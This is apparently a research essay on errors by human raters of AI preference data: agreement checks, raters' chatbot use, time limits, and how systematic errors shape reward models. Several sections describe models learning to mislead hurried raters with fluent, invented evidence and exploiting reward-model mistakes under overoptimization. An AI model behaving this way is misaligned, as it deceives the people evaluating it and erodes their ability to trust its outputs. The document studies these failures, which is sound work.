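When a comparison has no known correct answer, a vendor can give it to several raters and compare their choices. This catches people who click at random, but it can penalise a rater who notices something the others missed.

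Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 80 of them, and the other raters always choose the longer one. A rater who gets every comparison right will agree with the others 80% of the time. A rater who also always chooses the longer answer will get only 80 right but agree 100% of the time. If the vendor removes anyone below 85% agreement, it will remove the only rater whose choices are all correct.

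Raters can respond to this incentive without knowing one another. A rater who finds that response B states the law correctly, but expects most others to wrongly choose A, can protect their account by choosing A, in which case the check rewards them for predicting other raters' mistakes.

A lab can reduce this problem by comparing raters with experts instead of with each other. OpenAI did this in a 2020 summarisation project, which required a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with its researchers. Raters then have to predict what the researchers would choose, which is an improvement if the researchers checked the answers. But raters still have little reason to correct a mistake that the researchers would also make.

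### Raters who ask a chatbot

Pasting a comparison into a chatbot can save a rater several minutes of reading. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how common AI use was among crowd workers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise medical abstracts and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. Using a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries were written with AI, depending on the confidence threshold. They also recorded keystrokes, which showed that five summaries were written without pasting any text. The classifier labelled all five as human, which suggests few false accusations, though the sample is small.

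These figures are from June 2023 and were never a good estimate for preference comparisons, because the researchers chose a task that is tiring for people and easy for a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in later work by Veselovsky and others, up to 24% of participants used AI even after the researchers asked them not to.

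Newer estimates of AI use vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for copying, pasting and other signs of AI use. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, although all the participants had approval rates above 98%. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but the drop from four to none could be chance. They couldn't confirm who had used AI.

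Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence because they could see the conversations. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Participants used ChatGPT for only 1% of submissions, although 68% of them used it for at least one. The heaviest users, about 5% of participants, made 64% of the assisted submissions.

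Sehgal and colleagues also found that clients paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost the same share as for the rest. Clients paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended answers, so it would miss most AI help with preference comparisons.

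The 1% figure may be too low for raters at data vendors, because it leaves out other chatbots, which most participants also used, and because AI help was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. All the participants used ChatGPT regularly, however, so the figure may be too high for Prolific as a whole. It is good evidence about Prolific, but it doesn't measure AI use by commercial raters.

The usual signs of AI use are also missing from a preference comparison. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use, most often because of the writing style or an unusually quick submission. A click on "A is better" has no writing style, and a rater can wait before clicking to avoid a suspiciously quick submission.

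Reports from commercial projects show that some raters use chatbots, but not how many. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) describes a July 2026 New Scientist investigation, which found that many people who train AI models used chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. In September, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for such shortcuts.

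A chatbot may choose as well as a hurried rater, and it may catch an invented statute that the rater would have missed. It may also pass many of the vendor's checks, because it can often pick the obvious answer to a gold question, explain the choice fluently and match the choices of other raters who use the same chatbot.

### Spam, shared accounts and mistaken bans

Scale AI's later work for Google shows how monitoring can fail when a vendor recruits quickly. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 *Inc.* investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Scale's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to have people with relevant expertise train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

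A former manager who reviewed work on Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told *Inc.* that nobody verified the degrees some projects required. The manager recalled another department assigning 800 spammers to the team at once, with too few reviewers to track them down. Many spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale disputed the story, saying it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents show a serious problem inside the programme, but they don't establish how much spam reached Google or affected a model. The programme also included written work, so the spam may not have been in preference comparisons.

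Entry tests offer little protection if someone else can use the account afterwards. TrustMeBro, a news-summary site, describes online sellers offering verified or hacked accounts for Outlier, Mercor and Surge AI, but it is a weak source and gives no reliable measure of the trade. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin found closely related IP addresses for about 41% of participants. This could mean that one person was running several accounts, but people who share a network can also have similar addresses.

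Vendors that screen aggressively for AI-written work will also remove honest raters, because detectors mistake some human writing for AI output. Supervisors on the Bulba programme were advised to use one such detector, ZeroGPT. Detectors also miss some AI-written text. When Veselovsky and colleagues tested a different one, GPTZero, on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, it identified only six.

False flags from an AI detector can outnumber correct ones when few raters cheat. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 submissions used AI, and the detector flags 90% of the assisted submissions and 5% of the unassisted ones. It will flag 9 assisted submissions and about 50 unassisted ones, so roughly 85% of its flags will be wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 used AI, only about 11% would be wrong. A vendor therefore needs to know roughly how common cheating is before it can judge how likely a flag is to be correct.

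Scale left project files open to anyone with the link, according to a Business Insider investigation covered in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some spreadsheets labelled workers as cheating, and others listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Mistaken bans weaken the incentive to check answers carefully, because raters who expect to lose their accounts however carefully they work have less future work to protect.

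## How well raters find errors under a time limit

Raters who have only a few minutes to judge a long or technical answer make many mistakes, even when they are experienced and are paid more for being right. Few experiments vary the time allowed for the same judgments, so it is less clear how many of these mistakes a longer limit would prevent.

### Three minutes for a 16-minute read

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared raters' judgments with known correct answers on two tasks. For the first, they hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each rater saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on the same page. Raters earned $3 for a correct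 decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test whose passages average 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. At 240 words a minute, a passage that long would take about 16 minutes to read. In three minutes a rater could read about 720 words, less than a fifth of the passage, and would have no time left for the model's argument. Raters therefore had to skim or search for key phrases, and on average they used the full three minutes.

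For the second task, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had 10 minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem correctly. They could run the program on their own test inputs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers decided which programs were correct by running an average of 34 tests for each problem, so a student could easily accept a program that failed only on unusual inputs.

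Wen and colleagues began with 45 raters for the questions and 20 for the programs, then removed people from both groups who were inaccurate or careless, agreed blindly with the model, or appeared to be using ChatGPT. The remaining raters still misjudged 40.8% to 42.9% of the model's answers about passages and 31.3% of its programs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Low pay doesn't explain these results. A rater who was wrong 42.9% of the time earned about $2.36 per question, or $47 an hour if they took no breaks between questions. Raters also earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one, a much clearer reward for accuracy than most vendors offer.

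### More convincing wrong answers

The researchers then trained the models with RLHF and had raters judge the new outputs without telling them which model produced each one. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on untimed judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model whenever its code passed the two easiest tests.

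| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. Of every 100 wrong answers in the first row, raters accepted 41 before the model's training and 65 after it. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

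Raters' approval of the models' outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often used irrelevant evidence or switched from supporting one option to supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four of a student's tests, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

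None of this training used the timed raters' judgments, so the results show how well people can judge a trained model under a time limit, but not what a model would learn from their choices.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could not tell whether an argument was true. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna et al. estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, training could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

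They then reran the training for one of the three settings, the passage questions with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the passages shortened again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly. It less clearly explains the misleading behaviour, since the newer model and the smaller changes were enough to stop accuracy from falling as the reward rose, even with the text missing. This fits poorly with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible.

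The researchers also did not repeat the human study in their reexamination. They showed that corrected training made the model more accurate, but not how often its remaining errors would fool a rater. They did not rerun the other two settings either. For the programs, they found that the original training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code that students found hard to read.

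The original researchers replied that these were realistic design choices, not bugs. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because human raters with little time can't check a long text either, and they noted that popular training software often shortens inputs. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people could disagree about whether the effect was unintended. The comparison with human raters is only partly convincing, because a rater with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation, and the reward model wasn't given the passage. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the original paper also didn't discuss these choices, which readers needed to know about to judge whether the training was typical.

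### What the dispute leaves standing

Before the model was trained with RLHF, people with three minutes misjudged about two in five answers, and students with ten minutes misjudged nearly a third of the programs. These error rates don't depend on the disputed training. The error rates after RLHF also show that raters in a hurry often accept a fluent argument with invented evidence, however the model came to write it, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models write such arguments.

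Even the earlier figures come from small models that are now far out of date. When Chandna and colleagues tested the starting model for the passage questions, it chose answer B 88.5% of the time. Current models make fewer mistakes, but raters may find the remaining ones harder to spot, so raters' error rates today could be higher or lower. Most commercial raters also compare two complete answers instead of checking one answer against a long passage.

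Wen and colleagues also did not have any raters judge the same outputs without a time limit. Some of the questions and programs may have been too hard for their raters even with unlimited time.

### The same questions with and without a timer

Pang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of time from that of difficulty when they built their reading test. They collected timed and untimed answers from the same pool of 45 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had passed a qualifying reading test. In the timed version, workers read the question and four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and 5 more to choose. They got 48.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Without the time limit, their answers matched the accepted one 91.2% of the time.

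The gap of 43 percentage points overstates how much extra time alone would improve accuracy on an ordinary question. Question writers earned a bonus for questions that most timed workers got wrong, and the accepted answers came partly from the untimed workers' votes, which raises the untimed workers' score. Timed workers also improved with practice, from 39.5% accuracy in the first round to 58.4% in the last. That is still far below the untimed workers' 91.2%, and lack of time is very likely a large part of the reason.

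Giving people enough time cost less than one might expect. Untimed workers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage with 20 questions, or about three minutes per question, and earned 73 cents per question including bonuses. Timed workers spent just over a minute per question and earned 33 cents. Wen and colleagues also allowed three minutes per question, but assigned the questions at random, so raters couldn't count on using one careful reading for 20 judgments. OpenAI's book-summarising project grouped comparisons that relied on the same source to save reading time, and this could also make raters more accurate.

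A slightly longer limit may not improve accuracy. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions from the same test, each with two possible answers. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. In the main study, which had 194 workers and a 90-second limit, workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

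At 240 words a minute, a person can read 6% of an average passage in 60 seconds and 12% in 120. Under either limit, people have to search for key phrases, and another minute of searching may not help much if the answer depends on the whole story. Similarly, if raters checking the deposit question need four minutes to find and read the statute, raising the limit from two minutes to three won't help them, but raising it to six might.

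In the study by Parrish and colleagues, workers who saw only the passage chose the right answer 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong option. The Upwork raters, who had twice as long and were also given a model's argument, scored only 57% to 59%. The argument may have distracted or misled them, but the studies also differed in their questions, participants and scoring. For example, Wen and colleagues counted unsure raters as disagreeing with the model.

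### Judgments that need little time

Some judgments are no worse under a short time limit. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and removed each document from view after a set time. The workers agreed most with professional assessors when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document, and limiting the time improved quality overall. A reader can often recognise a document's topic from a few lines, and a timer may discourage people from getting distracted.

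In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), Lim, Larson and colleagues showed 30 people photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and asked them to name the breed. Extra viewing time helped less and less, and a majority vote kept the combined labels accurate. They propose time limits to make fixed payments fairer, since workers would then know roughly how long each task will take.

Identifying a dog breed requires no research, so this result is more relevant to judging tone or formatting than to checking a legal claim. Lim and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which mild time pressure improved students' reading comprehension but severe pressure worsened it. The best limit probably depends on how quickly someone can do the necessary check. Spotting an obvious formatting mistake takes seconds, while checking the number of days in a statute takes several minutes.

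### Why records of working time can mislead

Vendors already record how long each judgment takes, so they could look for a link between time and accuracy without running an experiment. The result would be difficult to interpret because harder comparisons take longer. Suppose raters spend two minutes on easy comparisons and get 90% right, and six minutes on hard ones and get 60% right. Slower judgments would be less accurate on average, even though limiting every comparison to two minutes might reduce accuracy on the hard ones to 50%.

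*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) describes a real task in which workers matched names in a text to people, places or organisations. Slower workers were more accurate on some names, faster workers were more accurate on others, and time made no difference on the rest. An average over all the names would hide these patterns.

Two studies from 2026 found that fast judgments were no worse, but neither shows what a longer limit would do. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 as the project went on. They spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they didn't, and the researchers, who measured quality by agreement rather than correctness, concluded that speed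 and quality were unrelated. All three also gave the same label in longer and longer runs as they worked, which could be due to declining attention or to the order of the tweets.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested preference comparisons against rubric scoring on outputs of different quality levels. Raters took a median of 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric, yet the comparisons were better at separating high-quality outputs from low-quality ones. The advantage was similar whether raters had worked quickly or slowly. This is good evidence that a quick comparison can be more informative than a slow rubric. It doesn't show whether the same raters would have made better comparisons with five minutes instead of two, because the study sorted judgments by the time raters took and didn't change the time they had.

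No published study has randomly assigned different time limits to a data vendor's raters and compared their accuracy on the same preference comparisons. Estimates of how much commercial timers reduce accuracy therefore have to rely on studies of freelancers, online workers and students doing other tasks.

### Which way hurried errors lean

Psychologists who study false news have run the kind of randomised experiments that are missing for AI raters. They ask people to judge whether short statements are true, a task that resembles checking a chatbot's claims more than naming dog breeds does.

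In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news headlines to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. Some headlines were genuine or accurately paraphrased, while others contained false information that GPT-4 had added. On randomly chosen occasions, people had only seven seconds to read the headline, but unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

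The time limit raised the average rating of false headlines by 0.22 points and had no significant effect on ratings of true ones. With the limit, people rated true headlines 0.82 points higher than false ones, a quarter less than the gap of about 1.09 points without it. If raters behave in the same way, a tight limit would raise their ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones.

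Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, found that time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones but did not change how inclined they were to call any headline true.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an unhurried reader rejects 80% of false headlines and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. A common measure of the ability to tell them apart is

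d′ = z(false headlines rejected) − z(true headlines rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The reader scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. If under pressure the reader rejects 70% of false headlines and 30% of true ones, the score falls to 1.05, but the reader is no more inclined to believe headlines in general. If the reader rejects 70% of false headlines and still only 20% of true ones, the score falls to 1.37 and the reader has also become more trusting.

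Time pressure could make raters err in both directions, which adds noise, or it could make them favour false statements, a bias that collecting more ratings won't remove. Sultan and colleagues found the first pattern, while the results of Shevchenko and colleagues look more like the second. The two teams applied time pressure differently and used different headlines, so it isn't clear which pattern to expect from raters who produce AI preference data.

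People can recover at least some of the accuracy they lose under time pressure. Shevchenko and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues in which people judged headlines under time pressure and then had a chance to revise their answers. The revised judgments were more accurate, and people were less likely to believe false headlines. A rater may need more than time to think, though, because thinking longer doesn't supply a fact the rater doesn't know, such as how many days a particular state allows.

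### Confident wording and missed errors

Even without a timer, raters may overlook a false claim that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer the same kinds of prompts with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Raters from Prolific, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked each answer for seven kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

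| Style of answer | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where raters reported the fewest. Even if every error raters reported was real, they found only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half of those in cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

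These proportions are rough. The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, about 60 per style, and left out answers in which the model refused to respond. They acknowledge that their judgments aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what the study was about. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

Hosking and colleagues set no time limit, but they paid a fixed 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical rater must have spent less than 2 minutes 46 seconds on a pair. Marking two answers for seven kinds of error takes 14 decisions, which leaves an average of under 12 seconds for each, including reading time, so few raters can have looked up many facts.

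Inattention alone doesn't explain why these raters missed most factual errors. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers secretly included answers to the wrong prompt, and raters gave them the lower score over 97% of the time. Raters also marked these answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed a general impression of each answer and let it influence their other judgments.

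In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to reward chatbot answers that were dense with information and references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They missed some factual errors, and disagreements persisted even after the researchers simplified the task. Parrish and colleagues measured a smaller effect of length. Every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long.

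Asking raters to look for specific errors first can make their overall scores more sensitive to those errors. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores from people who had just completed an error checklist were more closely related to almost every type of error than scores from people who gave only an overall score. But the checklist can't help with errors the rater misses, and it takes time to complete.

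Adding more raters doesn't help catch errors that most raters miss if the vendor takes a majority vote. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing a false claim. At least one will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22% of the time, which is less often than a single rater would. The vendor would do better to investigate any specific mistake that even one rater reports.

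## What a reward model learns from hurried judgments

If raters guess and their wrong choices follow no common pattern, these random errors partly cancel out, and a reward model can still learn which answer is better. But if hurried raters all fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, they make systematic errors, which add up, and the reward model learns the shortcut.

### One pair of answers, two ways of guessing

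Suppose answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but polished. Raters check the facts 30% of the time, and when they do, they always choose A. The result depends on which answer they choose the other 70% of the time.

Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is polished but wrong, and 30% of raters check the answers and choose A while the other 70% are too hurried to check. If the hurried raters flip a coin, A wins 65% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score 0.62 above B's. If they pick the polished answer, B wins 70% and scores 0.85 higher than A. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of either gap more precise but doesn't change the gap, so in the second case the wrong answer would still score higher.

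If hurried raters guess at random, taking the majority vote of three raises A's share from 65% to 72%. If they instead choose the more polished response, voting makes the result worse, and the majority can outvote the one rater who notices an error.

If raters always chose the more polished answer when they didn't check, they would have to check more than half of their comparisons for A to score higher. Real raters probably guess less consistently. If they check 30% of the time, B scores higher when they choose it in more than 71% of their guesses.

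Training the chatbot then widens the difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which each answer's share of the chatbot's output changes like this:

new share ∝ old share × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot starts out writing B 20% of the time and A 80%.

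| What raters do when they don't check | B before training | B after training, β = 1 | B after training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Choose the polished answer | 20% | 37% | 76% |

Raters check equally often in both rows.

### How much random error a reward model can absorb

Random errors still cost something. If a share f of the labels flips at random, a preference of p turns into:

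p′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an answer that is preferred 90% of the time still appears to be the better one, but is chosen in only 66% of comparisons. Choosing at random in 70% of comparisons has the same effect as flipping 35% of the labels.

When two answers are close and a fraction f of labels are flipped, a lab needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to measure the preference as precisely as it could without the flips. That is 4 times as many when 25% of labels are flipped and 11 times as many when 35% are. Raters who guess 70% of the time flip about 35% of their labels, since half their guesses are wrong. By this measure, hiring them saves money only if their labels cost less than an eleventh as much as careful ones.

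Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on the results. They concluded that performance held up until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The worst kept only 78.9%. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, it would have dropped to about 55%, barely better than guessing. The models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped, as the formula implies.

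The training formula may also matter when labels are noisy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested simulated raters with error rates from 5% to 38%, a range it describes as realistic for people. The usual Bradley-Terry reward models did better than an alternative based on ordinary classification when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

Real mistakes, however, are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose raters get 5% of easy comparisons wrong and 45% of hard ones. If half the comparisons are hard, the average error rate is only 25%, but a lab would need about 100 times as many labels on the hard ones to make up for the errors.

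*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state while working can push choices in one direction, mostly on prompts where that state affects judgment, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share the bias. A time limit for everyone on a project would be one such condition. The paper, which is theoretical, predicts that a reward model will probably absorb such a bias however large the dataset is.

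### What agreement rates can and can't reveal

OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts shows how much of raters' disagreement random error alone can explain. The project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), paid raters by the hour, however many comparisons they completed, and set minimum standards for speed and agreement. Raters spent thousands of hours on the 64,832 comparisons in the training data, an average of at least 1.8 minutes each.

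Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where enough raters had judged the same comparison, taking the majority choice among three of them raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But the researchers usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

Independent random errors roughly reproduce these figures. Suppose one summary in each pair is better, raters identify it 82% of the time and researchers 84% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). The same reasoning gives the other predictions:

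| Who is compared | Reported agreement | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 72% | 70% |
| One rater and a researcher | 72% | 72% |
| Majority of three raters and a researcher | 77% | 78% |
| Two researchers | 73% | 73% |

In this model, the majority of three raters is right 91% of the time. It agrees with a researcher less often because researchers also make mistakes.

The match between 72% and 73% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' 73% agreement with each other comes from a narrower set of comparisons, all between summaries by one small model. On that set, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, not 72%.

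The calculation also can't detect a bias that raters and researchers share. Suppose that on one pair in five, both groups prefer the worse summary as strongly as they prefer the better one on the rest. Every agreement rate in the table would stay the same, but a single rater would be right 69% of the time instead of 82%, and a majority of three would be right 75% of the time instead of 91%.

Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out raters who agreed less often with the researchers, but this did not make the reward model more accurate. Leaving out choices that raters had said they were less confident about made the model worse. Random error would explain both results, because a label that is right 65% of the time still carries some information, which is lost when the label is left out.

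It is unclear whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes per comparison or on new comparisons. Collecting three votes on each comparison would cut the number of different comparisons to a third. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, so cutting the data to a third would lower it by roughly 1.7%. More reliable labels could easily make up for that loss, but the researchers don't report testing this.

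### When higher scores mean worse answers

A reward model that ranks ordinary pairs of answers well can still fail once a chatbot trains against it. At first, the chatbot's scores rise and people like its answers more. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising but people like the answers less, which researchers call overoptimization. This happened with summaries in the 2020 project after long enough training against the reward model.

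Training searches for high scores, including undeserved ones. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its top score to 1 in every 100 answers. Someone who looks at one answer will probably miss the error. But if the chatbot writes 16 answers and returns the highest-scoring one, there is a 15% chance that at least one has an undeserved top score. With 1,024 answers, this is almost certain.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether random label errors could cause overoptimization. They built 13 simulated raters from OpenAI's language models and flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and had it pick the best of a growing number of answers. At 25%, but not at the lower rates, the quality of the chosen answers eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Flipping 25% of labels is equivalent to raters guessing on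 half of all comparisons.

The exact threshold probably depends on the model and the amount of data. Dubois and colleagues used a small model, LLaMA 7B, and also used simulated raters to judge the results. They saw overoptimization after training on real people's choices too, and suspect that inconsistent choices were part of the cause, but they could vary the error rate only in simulation.

This result is compatible with that of Shen and colleagues, who measured accuracy on ordinary pairs. Random errors cancel out only when there are enough labels about similar answers. In a limited dataset, some errors don't cancel, and these become fixed mistakes in the reward model. A few such mistakes hardly change its average accuracy, but a chatbot trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them.

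### Raters who looked for copied sentences

OpenAI's earlier work with GPT-2 and Scale AI's raters is the clearest published case of raters' quick checks shaping a model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that the trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

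The researchers offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model already copied some of the time, and those summaries tended to be accurate, so raters chose them and training made the model copy more. If so, the raters did what the instructions asked. Models that paraphrased more made far more mistakes. One was accurate on only 11 of 30 Reddit posts, compared with 26 for the model that copied.

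But accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that raters looked mainly for copying so that they could work quickly. This is supported by a comparison with no trained model involved, in which raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. The researchers give no timings or other direct evidence of how raters made their choices.

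Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four Reddit summaries. Researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 46% of the time. If the two groups differed only in random error, a rater and a researcher should have agreed about 52% of the time. The rate reported in the paper's appendix was 38%, plus or minus 5 points, so the raters seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not.

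In another task, which involved no facts to check, people chose the happiest continuation of a story. A rater and a researcher agreed 44% of the time, close to the 47% expected from random error. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper's main text puts rater-researcher agreement on the Reddit summaries at 46%, which contradicts the appendix.

Closer supervision can bring raters' standards into line with researchers' standards. For the 2020 project, OpenAI's researchers trained raters more closely, answered their questions in a chat room and collected labels in large batches. Raters and researchers then agreed about as often as they would if only random error caused their disagreements.

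### Length and lists

AlpacaFarm is one of the few projects to report pay, speed and preferences for surface features for the same raters. The raters earned 25 cents per pair and a median of $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per comparison. They preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time.

Training on these choices increased the average answer length from 278 characters to 683. Dubois and colleagues couldn't tell whether the longer answers were more truthful. When they asked who made Berlin, the original model replied in one sentence that the German people had. The trained model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly said Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, became the city's mayor.

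None of this proves that 43 seconds was too short, because longer answers often contain more useful information and the researchers had no comparison group with more time.

A reward model can also exaggerate its raters' preference for length. In the 2020 project, raters made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

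Some exaggeration of raters' preferences comes from using scores at all. Suppose raters choose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the answer with the list 0.64 higher. That answer now wins every such comparison, even though raters chose the other one about a third of the time.

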